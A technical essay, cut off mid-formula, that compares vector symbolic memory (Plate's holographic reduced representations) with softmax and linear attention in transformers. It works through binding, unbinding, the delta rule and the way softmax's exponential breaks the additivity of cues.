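# Where softmax attention breaks the algebra of vector symbolic binding and unbinding

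## Vector symbolic memory and attention side by side

Vector symbolic architectures are methods for storing structured information, such as which colour belongs to which shape, in vectors of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. They address an old problem in cognitive science, which is how a brain that works with patterns of activity spread over many cells can produce thought that seems to combine discrete symbols according to rules. Attention comes from machine learning. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, use it to carry information from one position in a text to another.

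Vector symbolic memory and softmax attention both use a cue to retrieve a stored item, and some researchers hold that they are fundamentally the same operation. If they are, the theory of vector symbolic memory applies to language models largely unchanged, including its account of adding two memories or two cues together. If they share only a purpose, some predictions carried over from one to the other will fail, and we should be able to identify them from the algebra.

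### Storing pairs in one vector

The simplest way to store a set of vectors is to add them up, which the field calls bundling. A sum of a few long random vectors resembles each of its members and hardly anything else, so comparing a vector with the sum shows whether it is a member. But the sum doesn't record which vectors were paired. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) gives the standard example, in which the sum for "red circle" and "blue triangle" is the same vector as the sum for "red triangle" and "blue circle".

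Binding repairs this by combining two vectors, a role (colour) and a filler (red), through something like multiplication. The product resembles neither vector. Unbinding recovers the filler from a sum of such products by applying an inverse, or an approximate inverse, of the role. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, 2025), which builds the programming language Lisp out of such vectors, lists what a system needs to count as a vector symbolic architecture. Its product must be bilinear (linear in each of the two vectors), yield a vector from the same space, and have an approximate inverse. The system also needs a rule for choosing the vectors that serve as symbols, a measure of similarity, and a memory of known symbols for use after lossy operations.

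Plate's version, usually abbreviated HRR, uses circular convolution as its product. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length $d$,

$$(a \circledast b)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} a_k\, b_{j-k},$$

with subscripts that wrap around at $d$. With $d = 3$ the first element of the product is $a_0b_0 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$. All nine products of an element of $a$ with an element of $b$ turn up somewhere in the result, three to each element. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) accordingly describes circular convolution as an outer product (the full $d \times d$ table of pairwise products) projected back onto $d$ dimensions. The projection is the reason for using it. A bound pair has the same length as its parts, so it can itself become a filler in a larger structure, whereas a memory that keeps the whole table grows with every level of nesting.

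The vectors need suitably distributed elements, so Plate draws each element independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$, such as a normal distribution. The expected length of a vector is then 1, and the dot product of two different vectors has mean zero and variance $1/d$, so they are nearly orthogonal when $d$ is large.

The approximate inverse takes very little computation. It is the involution $a^*$, which keeps the first element in place and reverses the order of the rest, so $(a_0, a_1, a_2, a_3)$ becomes $(a_0, a_3, a_2, a_1)$. Convolving $a^*$ with $a \circledast b$ gives a noisy copy of $b$.

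Now take an object that is red, circular and small. One vector holds all three facts:

$$m = \text{colour} \circledast \text{red} + \text{shape} \circledast \text{circle} + \text{size} \circledast \text{small}.$$

To read the colour, convolve $m$ with the involution of the colour role:

$$\text{colour}^* \circledast m = \underbrace{\text{colour}^* \circledast \text{colour} \circledast \text{red}}_{\text{target: roughly red}} + \underbrace{\text{colour}^* \circledast \text{shape} \circledast \text{circle} + \text{colour}^* \circledast \text{size} \circledast \text{small}}_{\text{crosstalk}}.$$

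The last two terms are crosstalk, the noise that other stored pairs add to a read. Each is a product of three unrelated random vectors and doesn't resemble any stored vector.

Red makes up only about a quarter of the result's expected squared length. The target term has an expected squared length of about 2, of which 1 comes from red and 1 from the imperfect inverse, and each of the two crosstalk terms adds 1 more. The cosine between the result and red is therefore about 0.5, but red is still easy to identify. For this example with $d = 512$, Plate's table of variances gives a dot product with red that has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The dot products with circle, small and blue all have a mean of zero. Their standard deviations are about 0.10 for circle and small, and about 0.09 for blue, which is not in the memory. Every further pair adds crosstalk, which limits how many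 pairs one vector can usefully hold.

In a richer example, Plate used 512-element vectors to encode "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a label for eating, an agent role bound to Mark and an object role bound to the fish. Unbinding the agent gave a vector whose dot product was 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. John and Paul scored so high because Plate built the vectors for people partly from shared features. When he asked for the object of "John ate", which has none, the best match was only 0.07.

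A noisy vector that merely resembles red is not yet an answer, and a system that goes on computing with it accumulates error. HRR systems therefore pass the result through a cleanup memory, a store of known clean vectors that replaces a noisy vector by the stored one most like it. Plate requires this store to contain every item that the system can produce. It must either return the closest item or signal that nothing is close enough. In his simulations it was just an array, searched by computing all the dot products. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly complain that the choice of cleanup memory is an embarrassment that people in the field tend to gloss over, and they write the usual one out. If the rows of a matrix $M$ are the known vectors and $p$ is the noisy probe, the memory returns

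$$M^{\top}\, \text{hardmax}(Mp),$$

where hardmax puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 everywhere else. Put softmax in place of hardmax and the formula looks a good deal like attention, which is why some authors regard softmax as a cleanup memory in its own right.

### What the algebra guarantees

Plate notes that addition and circular convolution of vectors follow the rules of ordinary algebra. Both operations are commutative and associative, and convolution distributes over addition. The comparison with attention depends on how far reading from memory preserves these properties.

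To begin with, an approximate inverse exists. For every role $r$ there is a vector $r^*$, computed from $r$ alone, such that

$$r^* \circledast (r \circledast f) \approx f \quad \text{for any filler } f.$$

The size of the error is easiest to see after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a vector as $d$ frequency components, each with a magnitude and a phase. Circular convolution then becomes component-by-component multiplication. The involution keeps every magnitude and reverses the phase, so the components of $r^* \circledast r$ are the squared magnitudes $|\hat r_k|^2$. The involution is an exact inverse when these all equal 1, as *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) also notes. Plate calls vectors that meet this condition "unitary". For random vectors, the squared magnitudes average 1 but vary widely. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), which defines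 the same operations for messages between software agents, attributes the residual noise to departures from 1. The error compounds in a stack that Plate builds from repeated binding. If a fixed vector $p$ is not unitary, each push followed by a pop convolves the items underneath with $p \circledast p^*$ and slowly corrupts them.

An exact inverse also exists if no frequency component of the role is zero. It takes the reciprocal of each component, whereas the involution reverses its phase. The exact inverse recovers the filler perfectly from a single clean pair, but it tends to do worse than the involution on a sum of pairs. At a frequency where the role has a magnitude of 0.1, the exact inverse multiplies the crosstalk by ten, while the involution multiplies it by a tenth. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) reports that Plate and others used only the involution because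 its approximation error was smaller than the exact inverse's error from numerical instability.

Unbinding also distributes over a sum of stored pairs:

$$r^* \circledast (m_1 + m_2) = r^* \circledast m_1 + r^* \circledast m_2.$$

This equality is exact. Each pair contributes the same term to a read regardless of what else is in the memory. Storing a fourth fact about the object, such as its texture, adds one crosstalk term to the answer to "colour?" and leaves the three existing terms unchanged. Splitting a memory in two, reading the halves separately and adding the answers gives the same result as reading the whole memory.

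Finally, the read is linear. In the memory this adds little to distributivity, only that a memory multiplied by two gives an answer multiplied by two. Linearity in the cue is a separate matter, and it depends on the choice of inverse. The involution merely reorders elements, so the involution of a sum is the sum of the involutions, and a cue made of two roles retrieves both fillers at once:

$$(\text{colour} + \text{shape})^* \circledast m \approx \text{red} + \text{circle} + \text{noise}.$$

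Unbinding with the exact inverse is not linear in the cue, because the reciprocal of a sum is not the sum of the reciprocals. At a frequency where two roles both have the component 1, the inverses of the separate roles add up to 2, but the inverse of their sum is 0.5. Doubling the cue also halves the answer. So even within HRR, the definition of unbinding does not guarantee linearity in the cue, and it would be unfair to hold attention to a standard that an HRR memory with exact inverses also fails. Unbinding with the involution is linear in the cue, though, and Plate recommends it for ordinary random vectors.

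### One attention head

Vaswani and colleagues proposed the transformer's form of attention in 2017. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel on the same tokens (words or pieces of words). Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Take the query $q$ of the current token, and let $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the keys and values at the positions from which the head can draw. The score of position $i$ is the scaled dot product

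$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, each between 0 and 1, which together sum to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i.$$

Multiplying all the scores by an inverse temperature $\beta$ before softmax is often useful. Standard attention has $\beta = 1$, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weights on the item with the highest score.

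To run the red circle example through attention, let the keys be colour, shape and size, let the values be red, circle and small, and suppose that a query for colour scores 4 on its own key and 0 on the others. The exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1, so the head returns about 96.5% red, 1.8% circle and 1.8% small. With $\beta = 2$, the share of red rises to 99.9%. The other pairs contribute a little of their own values, circle and small, whereas in the HRR read they contributed products that resemble no stored item.

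### The claimed match

Proponents of the correspondence describe it in nearly these terms. Queries and keys define the space of roles, values encode fillers, and the attention weights perform a soft unbinding, retrieving fillers according to how similar their roles are to the cue. Residual connections perform bundling by adding each layer's output to a running vector for each token.

| Vector symbolic memory | Transformer |
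|---|---|
| Role | Key |
| Filler | Value |
| Cue | Query |
| Unbinding | Softmax weights, applied to the values |
| Bundling | Addition in the residual connections |

Proponents also treat the keys and values that a model stores as a text grows as a growing sum of bound pairs. They liken rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, to the permutations that vector symbolic systems use to mark order. They explain familiar errors of language models in the same terms. A model that confuses two variables, on this account, has separated its roles and fillers too weakly or has overwritten a binding. This conceptual synthesis draws together earlier findings, offers metrics for how closely a model follows the algebra and lists experiments worth running, but it reports no experiments of its own.

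*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, by Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, reports experiments indicating that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses bundling and binding of nearly orthogonal vectors in a way similar to vector symbolic architectures. An HRR memory needs near-orthogonality to work, but near-orthogonality alone does not make a softmax read distributive or linear. Predictions about added memories and added cues depend on those two properties.

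The table also has no row for binding. In the formula for the head, no key ever multiplies its value, and the two are linked only by a shared index $i$. *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2023) shows what attention looks like with actual binding. Its model, the Hrrformer, convolves each key with its value, adds up the products and unbinds the sum with the exact inverse of the query. The resulting vector is so noisy that using it directly reduced performance to random guessing. The model therefore compares it with each original value, applies softmax to the similarities and uses the resulting weights on the original values. The paper describes the result as "not mathematically equivalent" to ordinary self-attention. The Hrrformer shows that an attention-like layer can be built out of HRR operations, but not that attention as it already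 exists contains them.

The proponents make their claim on the condition that the keys are nearly orthogonal, the attention weights sparse and the normalisation stable. Nearly orthogonal keys keep the scores of the wrong items close to zero, and sparse weights keep the wrong values out of the average. Stable normalisation stops the overall scale of the scores from drifting, which would make the same query give a sharp read in one context and a blurred one in another. The proponents leave open whether near-orthogonality and sparsity are enough to guarantee a well-formed binding operator with an inverse based on similarity.

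All of these conditions, though, concern whether the head returns the right filler. A lookup table also does this, without noise, but it isn't expected to return the sum of two entries when queried with the sum of their keys. As the attention weights become sparser, the head behaves more like such a table. Meeting the conditions could therefore make retrieval more accurate but the algebra of the read less like Plate's.

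## Linear attention, where the unbinding algebra holds

Take the softmax out of an attention head and what remains is a memory that obeys the algebra of unbinding exactly. It also contains the binding operation that standard attention lacks. Use the raw dot products of the query and the keys as weights, leave out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, and regroup:

$$o = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top} q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q = Wq.$$

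Each $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is an outer product, so here the key does multiply its value. The head sums these outer products into one matrix $W$ and reads it by multiplying $W$ by the query. This is the simplest form of linear attention, and *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) derives it the same way. Softmax prevents this regrouping because the exponential acts on the query and key together, so neither can be factored out.

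With keys and values of length 128, the matrix holds 16,384 numbers, however long the text. A standard head stores every key and value separately, which takes 256 numbers per token and exceeds the size of the matrix after 64 tokens. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, conclude that without softmax (or something like it) this growing store is no more powerful than the fixed-size matrix, since the two compute identical outputs. Linear attention is called "linear" mainly because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square.

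### Tensor products and fast weights

Paul Smolensky proposed outer products as a binding operation in 1990, calling the results tensor product representations. A structure is a sum of outer products of roles and fillers, and unbinding multiplies that sum by a vector matched to the role. Schlag and colleagues write that roles and fillers "directly translate into keys and values". *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that the matrix corresponds to the bundle and reading it with a query corresponds to unbinding. Kohonen had already described this kind of memory in 1972 as a correlation matrix memory.

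Schmidhuber arrived at the same formula in the early 1990s from another direction. In an ordinary network the weights stop changing once training ends. He proposed a network that goes on rewriting the weights of a second network as input arrives, and called the changing weights fast weights. In linear attention, $W$ is the second network, and each token changes it by one outer product:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

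The slow weights are the learned matrices that turn a token into its query, key and value. Schlag and colleagues point out that linear attention differs here from Smolensky's original scheme, in which a designer who already knew the structure to be stored chose the roles. A fast weight programmer learns its keys instead, and they are not guaranteed to be orthogonal.

### Checking the properties

Suppose that they do, and that each key has length 1. Then every key is its own exact inverse:

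$$W k_j = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top} k_j) = v_j,$$

because $k_i^{\top}k_j$ is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. A query equal to the colour key returns red, with no crosstalk to clean up.

The algebra also holds for keys that are linearly independent but not orthogonal. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives this more general condition for roles, which requires that no role be a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has a dual vector, whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other, and reading with the dual vector recovers the filler without error. For the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, reading with the first key returns the first value plus 0.6 of the second, while reading with its dual, $(1, -0.75)$, returns the first value alone.

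A dual vector, however, depends on all the roles in the memory, whereas HRR computes the involution of a role from that role alone. A query that reads a value exactly may therefore stop doing so when another key is added. A space of $d_k$ dimensions also holds at most $d_k$ linearly independent keys, so no set of queries can read every pair exactly once there are more than $d_k$ of them. Sieberling and colleagues note that retrieval then degrades gradually, with each wrong value contributing in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. This crosstalk consists of other stored values, as in a softmax head.

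The remaining properties hold for any keys, orthogonal or not. The read distributes over added memories:

$$(W_1 + W_2)\,q = W_1 q + W_2 q.$$

It is linear in the query:

$$W(a q_1 + b q_2) = a\,W q_1 + b\,W q_2.$$

And it is linear in the values, since each value enters the sum once, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on any value:

$$\sum_i (k_i^{\top} q)(a v_i + b v_i') = a\sum_i (k_i^{\top} q)\,v_i + b\sum_i (k_i^{\top} q)\,v_i'.$$

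With orthonormal keys, querying with the sum of the colour and shape keys returns red plus circle. HRR returns the same sum with added noise.

### Circular convolution as a compressed outer product

Linear attention still isn't quite a vector symbolic architecture by Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly's criteria, because its binding product is a matrix of $d^2$ numbers rather than another vector of length $d$. Smolensky handled nesting by treating the matrix as one long vector and binding it to another role, which multiplies the size by $d$ at every level.

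Circular convolution shrinks this table by summing $d$ of its cells for each element of the result. For the 512-element vectors in Plate's examples, this reduces 262,144 numbers to 512. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* describes the result as a lossy compression that depends on the basis, meaning the choice of coordinates.

Adding up cells is a linear operation, so compressing a sum of tables gives the same vector as compressing each table and adding the results. HRR therefore keeps distributivity and linearity. It loses the exact inverse, and orthogonal roles don't restore it. The crosstalk from shape vanishes for every filler only if the whole vector $\text{colour}^* \circledast \text{shape}$ is zero. Its first element is the dot product of colour and shape, so orthogonality makes that element zero but leaves the other 511 unchanged.

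*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) describes the resulting noise as the disadvantage of HRR, because it limits how deeply structures can nest in practice, and proposes an exactly reversible alternative. HRR's circular convolution is still closely related to the outer product. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* cites a general formulation by Hiratani and Sompolinsky, "quadratic binding", that covers both.

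### Overwriting and the delta rule

Suppose someone paints the red circle blue. Linear attention adds the outer product of blue and the colour key to the matrix, and the next query for colour returns

$$(W + \text{blue}\;\text{colour}^{\top})\,\text{colour} = \text{red} + \text{blue}.$$

Perfectly orthogonal keys are no help here, because the old pair and the new one share a key. To get rid of red, the memory has to subtract it, and to subtract it, it first has to look up what is stored. The delta rule does both in one step:

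$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The term $W_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the memory currently returns for the key. The update writes only the difference between the new value and that one, scaled by $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token (not an inverse temperature here). If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the next read with that key returns exactly $v_t$. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, it returns half red and half blue. A query orthogonal to the key returns the same value as before. Smolensky and colleagues use the same operation to change the value of a variable in a tensor product memory, with one term that inserts the new filler and another that removes the old.

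Irie and Gershman explain the contrast by what each rule reduces. The delta rule takes a step to reduce the squared error, $\tfrac12\lVert v_t - Wk_t\rVert^2$, so it stops writing once the memory returns the right value. Plain addition takes a step to reduce $-v_t^{\top}Wk_t$, which has no minimum, and storing the same pair ten times makes the answer ten times as large.

Schlag and colleagues tested the update rules on sequences of 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values. Keys recurred with new values, and the model had to return the latest one. Plain addition failed, and the delta rule did better than the other rules they tried. The memory had room for all 20 keys, so crowding doesn't explain the failure. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) presents the delta rule as a remedy for limited capacity, but the rule also helps when capacity is sufficient.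 On the WikiText-103 benchmark, the delta rule lowered a small language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 38.3 to 35.5. A softmax transformer scored 34.1.

Designers have kept the rule and added ways to discard stored information. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) puts four such models in a common notation. DeltaNet uses the rule as above. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole matrix by a learned factor at each token, while Kimi Delta Attention gives each key dimension its own factor. Gated DeltaNet-2 sets the strengths of erasing and writing separately.

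The delta rule has an algebraic price. Multiplying out the update gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top},$$

so each write also acts on everything stored before it. Painting the circle blue and then green leaves a different memory from green and then blue. The matrix built from a whole text is no longer the sum of the matrices built from its two halves, and bundling by simple addition is gone. But the read is still a matrix multiplication. It stays linear in the query and in the matrix, and for fixed keys and write strengths it stays linear in the values too.

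### The softmax read as a linear read and a division

Most versions of linear attention pass the keys and queries through a fixed function $\phi$, called a feature map, before taking dot products. A common choice adds 1 to each positive element and replaces each negative element $x$ by $e^x$, which keeps all the weights positive. Dividing by the sum of the weights then turns the output into an average:

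$$o = \frac{W_\phi\,\phi(q)}{z^{\top}\phi(q)}, \qquad W_\phi = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}, \qquad z = \sum_i \phi(k_i).$$

The numerator is still an unbinding, with $\phi(k_i)$ as the role and $\phi(q)$ as the cue. It is linear in $\phi(q)$, but it is linear in $q$ only in the version without a feature map. For two queries with positive elements, this feature map sends the sum to $q_1 + q_2 + 1$, while the mapped queries sum to $q_1 + q_2 + 2$.

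Softmax attention has the same form, with a feature map that is infinitely long. To see why, absorb the scaling constant into the query and expand the exponential as a Taylor series:

$$e^{q\cdot k} = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{(q\cdot k)^n}{n!}.$$

A power of a dot product is itself a dot product of longer vectors. In two dimensions,

$$(q\cdot k)^2 = (q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)^2 = (q_1^2,\; q_1q_2,\; q_2q_1,\; q_2^2)\cdot(k_1^2,\; k_1k_2,\; k_2k_1,\; k_2^2).$$

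Each of the long vectors is the outer product of a vector with itself, written out as a list. Write $x^{\otimes n}$ for the list of all $d^n$ products of $n$ elements of $x$. Then $(q\cdot k)^n = q^{\otimes n}\cdot k^{\otimes n}$, and the feature map

$$\phi(x) = \Big(1,\; x,\; \frac{x^{\otimes 2}}{\sqrt{2!}},\; \frac{x^{\otimes 3}}{\sqrt{3!}},\; \dots\Big)$$

satisfies $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k) = e^{q\cdot k}$. Put it into the formula above and the result is softmax attention exactly. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, accordingly describe linear attention as the replacement of an infinite feature map by a finite one.

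Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, use the expansion to rewrite the softmax numerator as an infinite sum of linear memories. Memory $n$ binds each value to $k^{\otimes n}$, and its output is weighted by $1/n!$ in the sum. For keys of length 64, the memory matrix has 64 columns at $n=1$, 4,096 at $n=2$ and 262,144 at $n=3$. Linear attention is the $n=1$ term. Sieberling and colleagues bind each value to two separate keys, which gives something close to the $n=2$ term and let the memory hold more pairs in their tests.

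How much the other terms matter depends on the score. At a score of 0.1, the terms for $n=0$ and $n=1$ add up to 1.1, about 99.5% of the exponential. At a score of 4, as in the colour example, the exponential is 54.6 and the $n=1$ term contributes only 4. Reaching 98% requires all the terms up to $n=8$. So linear attention approximates softmax well when the scores are small and the head weights items almost equally, but poorly when the head puts most of its weight on one item.

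The $n=0$ term equals 1 for every item whatever the query, so it adds the unweighted sum of all the values to the numerator. This is why the softmax head returned 1.8% of circle and 1.8% of small for colour, although both had a score of 0. Linear attention with the same scores returns four times red and nothing else.

The softmax read differs from linear attention in exactly two operations, the exponential and the division. The exponential makes the read non-linear in the query, and the division makes each item's share depend on the other items in the memory. Cerruti and colleagues identify the same two operations as what linear attention gives up.

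Mongaras and Larson also trained language models of about 300 million parameters in which they replaced the softmax denominator, the sum of exponentials, with the vector length of the numerator. On three datasets the training loss stayed close to that of ordinary softmax, so the precise denominator may matter little for learning, at least at that scale. It still matters for the algebra. Softmax attention is linear in the values, but their variant is not, because the length of the numerator depends on the values.

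When the query and keys are fixed, the softmax weights $\alpha_i$ are constant, because neither the exponential nor the division involves the values. The output $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ is therefore linear in the values. If blue replaces red in the example while the colour key stays the same, the output changes by exactly 0.965 times the difference between blue and red. In a working transformer, changing a value without changing its key is harder, because the model computes them from the same vector, and a change to that vector usually alters both.

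## The exponential: why a sum of cues does not retrieve a sum of contents

Vector symbolic unbinding with the involution is linear in both the cue and the values, so a cue that sums two roles can retrieve both fillers. In attention, the query affects the output only through the exponential, which turns sums into products.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) describes how keys correspond to roles and calls softmax a "smooth unbinding operator". It lists four ways in which real models depart from vector symbolic algebra: keys overlap, attention isn't sparse, heads serve several functions at once, and successive layers blend roles with fillers. Better training might fix all of these, but it can't remove the exponential, which the paper doesn't list.

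### Adding two cues

Take two queries $a$ and $b$, with the scaling constant absorbed into them, and write $\alpha_i(q)$ for the weight that query $q$ gives to item $i$. Since $e^{(a+b)\cdot k_i} = e^{a\cdot k_i}\,e^{b\cdot k_i}$, the weights of the summed query are

$$\alpha_i(a+b) = \frac{\alpha_i(a)\,\alpha_i(b)}{\sum_j \alpha_j(a)\,\alpha_j(b)}.$$

The denominators of the two separate reads cancel, so the attention pattern of the summed query is the item-by-item product of the two separate patterns, rescaled to sum to 1. A vector symbolic read gives the sum of the two patterns instead.

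Suppose a memory stores a red striped circle as three key-value pairs: colour and red, shape and circle, pattern and striped. Cue A is meant to retrieve the colour but also partly matches the pattern key, so it scores the three keys (4, 0, 3). Cue B is meant to retrieve the shape and scores them (0, 4, 3). The exponentials for cue A are 54.6, 1 and 20.1, which gives red 72% of the weight. The summed cue has scores of (4, 4, 6) and exponentials of 54.6, 54.6 and 403.4.

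| | Red | Circle | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A alone | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Cue B alone | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two reads | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| One read with A + B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Neither cue asked for the pattern, yet the summed cue retrieves mostly "striped".

Striped also has the largest share in linear attention, which returns four times red, four times circle and six times striped. Its share is 43%, the same as in each separate linear read, so adding the cues doesn't change it. Under softmax, striped's share rises from 27% in each separate read to 79% with the summed cue. The summed cue's greater length explains only part of this increase, because averaging the cues instead gives scores of (2, 2, 3), and striped still gets 58%.

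Multiplying attention patterns is useful for finding an item that matches every cue, such as something both red and round. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) multiplies attention maps to express "and", by analogy with the intersection of two sets. *HLA* (2026), which multiplies several scores to build a form of linear attention, describes a "product-of-experts effect" in which a key scores highly only if every factor scores it highly. Retrieving the colour and also the shape requires a union instead, which the summed query doesn't provide when some third item matches both cues.

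The shared match can be quite weak. An item that scores 2 on both cues gets only 12% of the weight in each separate read, but in the summed read it gets a third, the same as red and circle. The problem gets worse with more cues. With five cues, each scoring 4 on its own item and 1.2 on a shared one, the shared item gets 5% in every separate read and 60% when the cues are added. A linear read gives it 23% whether the cues are read separately or added.

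Adding two cues can work when no item matches both. Scores of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) add up to (4, 4, 0), which gives red and circle just under half the weight each, as averaging the separate reads would. In this case attention resembles HRR unbinding, but the split is even only because both cues match their keys equally well. If the colour cue scores 6 on its key, the sum is (6, 4, 0) and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A linear read would divide the total 0.6 to 0.4, and the average of two separate softmax reads would be close to half and half. To keep the split within 60 to 40, the two scores must lie within about 0.4 of each other.

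Orthogonal keys and sparse attention, Dhayalkar's conditions for a good match with vector symbolic algebra, don't help with this. The (6, 4, 0) example has no crosstalk between the cues, yet the split is still 88 to 12. Doubling the inverse temperature makes the attention sparser and changes the split to 98 to 2.

### Bundled keys

The score is symmetric in query and key, so the same rule applies to a key made of several features. In a linear memory, storing a value under the sum of two features is the same as storing it twice, once under each:

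$$v\,(f_1 + f_2)^{\top} = v f_1^{\top} + v f_2^{\top}.$$

Softmax and linear attention respond differently to a sum of cues. Suppose there are four objects, a red circle, a red triangle, a blue circle and a blue triangle, and each has a key that adds a colour feature to a shape feature. Each key scores 3 points for every feature it shares with a query for the red circle, so the scores are 6, 3, 3 and 0. Softmax gives the red circle 91% of the weight. Linear attention gives it half, and gives the red triangle and the blue circle a quarter each.

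If each object is instead stored separately under each of its two features, making eight entries, the linear read is unchanged. In the softmax read, the red circle's weight falls from 91% to 48%, because the two matching features now contribute a sum of exponentials, $e^3 + e^3$, whereas the bundled key contributed their product, $e^3 \times e^3$.

Mongaras and Larson attribute softmax's greater expressiveness to such multiplicative interactions between the dimensions of queries and keys, which occur at every order of the Taylor expansion. The second-order term contains the product $(q\cdot f_1)(q\cdot f_2)$, which is zero unless the query matches both features. Linear attention has no such term. If the query is also a bundle, its score is a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature, and the exponential turns that sum into a product with one factor per pair.

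This failure of additivity is useful because it lets a softmax head pick out a conjunction of features from keys that merely add them up, which a linear read of the same keys does only weakly. But it also prevents the head from treating a bundled key as a set of independent entries.

### Doubling a cue

Doubling the query of a linear memory doubles the output. In a softmax read, the weights can't all double, because they still sum to 1. Doubling a query adds it to itself, so by the product rule it squares each weight, and normalization then rescales the results. For cue A, this raises the share of red from 72% to 88% and lowers the share of striped from 27% to 12%.

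*Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that multiplying a query by $c$ turns a ratio $p$ between two weights into $p^c$. In this example, the ratio of red to striped goes from 2.7 to 7.4. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) notes that as a query's length grows without bound, all the weight goes to the top-scoring item. The length of a query is therefore an inverse temperature for that query alone.

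Given a zero query, a linear memory returns the zero vector, but softmax attention returns the plain average of all the values. Negating the colour cue makes a linear memory return minus red, whereas a softmax head shifts its weight to everything except red. Subtracting cues therefore doesn't subtract their contents under softmax. In an HRR memory, the shape cue minus the colour cue retrieves roughly circle minus red. If the two cues have clean scores of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), their difference is (4, −4, 0), and softmax returns 98% circle, most of the rest striped, and almost no red, positive or negative.

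Linear attention with a denominator loses proportional scaling in another way. The length of $\phi(q)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so doubling it doesn't change the output. Fan and colleagues think this partly explains why linear attention performs worse. When they divided every query by its length in a small image classifier with softmax attention, accuracy dropped from 72.2% to 70.0%, close to the 69.8% of a linear version. But dividing by the length also changes the overall size of the scores, so the flatter patterns they observed could come from lower scores everywhere as well as from the lost differences between queries. *Norm×Direction* (2025) reports that longer queries in softmax attention had a strong tendency to have more concentrated weights, while the length of the keys was only weakly related to concentration.

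Key length, by contrast, scales one item's scores for all queries. In a linear memory, doubling the colour key, doubling its value and storing the pair twice all have the same effect, because the product is bilinear. With cue A, each returns eight times red plus three times striped. In a softmax head, doubling the colour key raises red's weight from 72% to 99%, while storing the pair twice raises it to 84%. Doubling the value leaves the weights unchanged and returns 1.44 times red.

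Trained models use key length. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, swapped key lengths between tokens at the same position in different texts, keeping the keys' directions unchanged. This raised the prediction loss by 0.188 in a standard model of 190 million parameters, but by only 0.00012 in a model with query-key normalisation.

OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 use this normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a controlled length before the dot product to stop scores from growing during training. Doubling a query before that step barely changes the scores, so even the sharpening effect disappears. Yet at 7 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues measured a training loss of 2.24 with the normalisation and 2.25 without it. Models evidently don't need length as a signal, even if they use it when it is available.

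Normalising the summed cue doesn't restore additivity. If two perpendicular cues of equal length are added and the sum is scaled back to the length of one cue, scores of (4, 4, 6) become about (2.8, 2.8, 4.2), and striped still gets 67% of the weight.

### Cues that partly match

A linear read also responds in proportion to how well a cue matches. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) tested how softmax compares. It relates forms of attention to models of animal learning, a field in which psychologists measure how far a response to one stimulus carries over to similar ones.

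Qiao varied the similarity $\rho$ between a test cue and a stored cue and measured the response. Random unit vectors went directly into the attention formulas, so the experiment tests the read itself and not what a network learns to do with it. Each condition had one run with a batch of 2,048. For linear attention, a straight line accounted for 99.987% of the variation in the response ($R^2 = 0.99987$). Qiao describes this as a consequence of the dot product and not a discovery.

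For softmax, the response has the form

$$\frac{c\,e^{\rho/\tau}}{c\,e^{\rho/\tau} + m},$$

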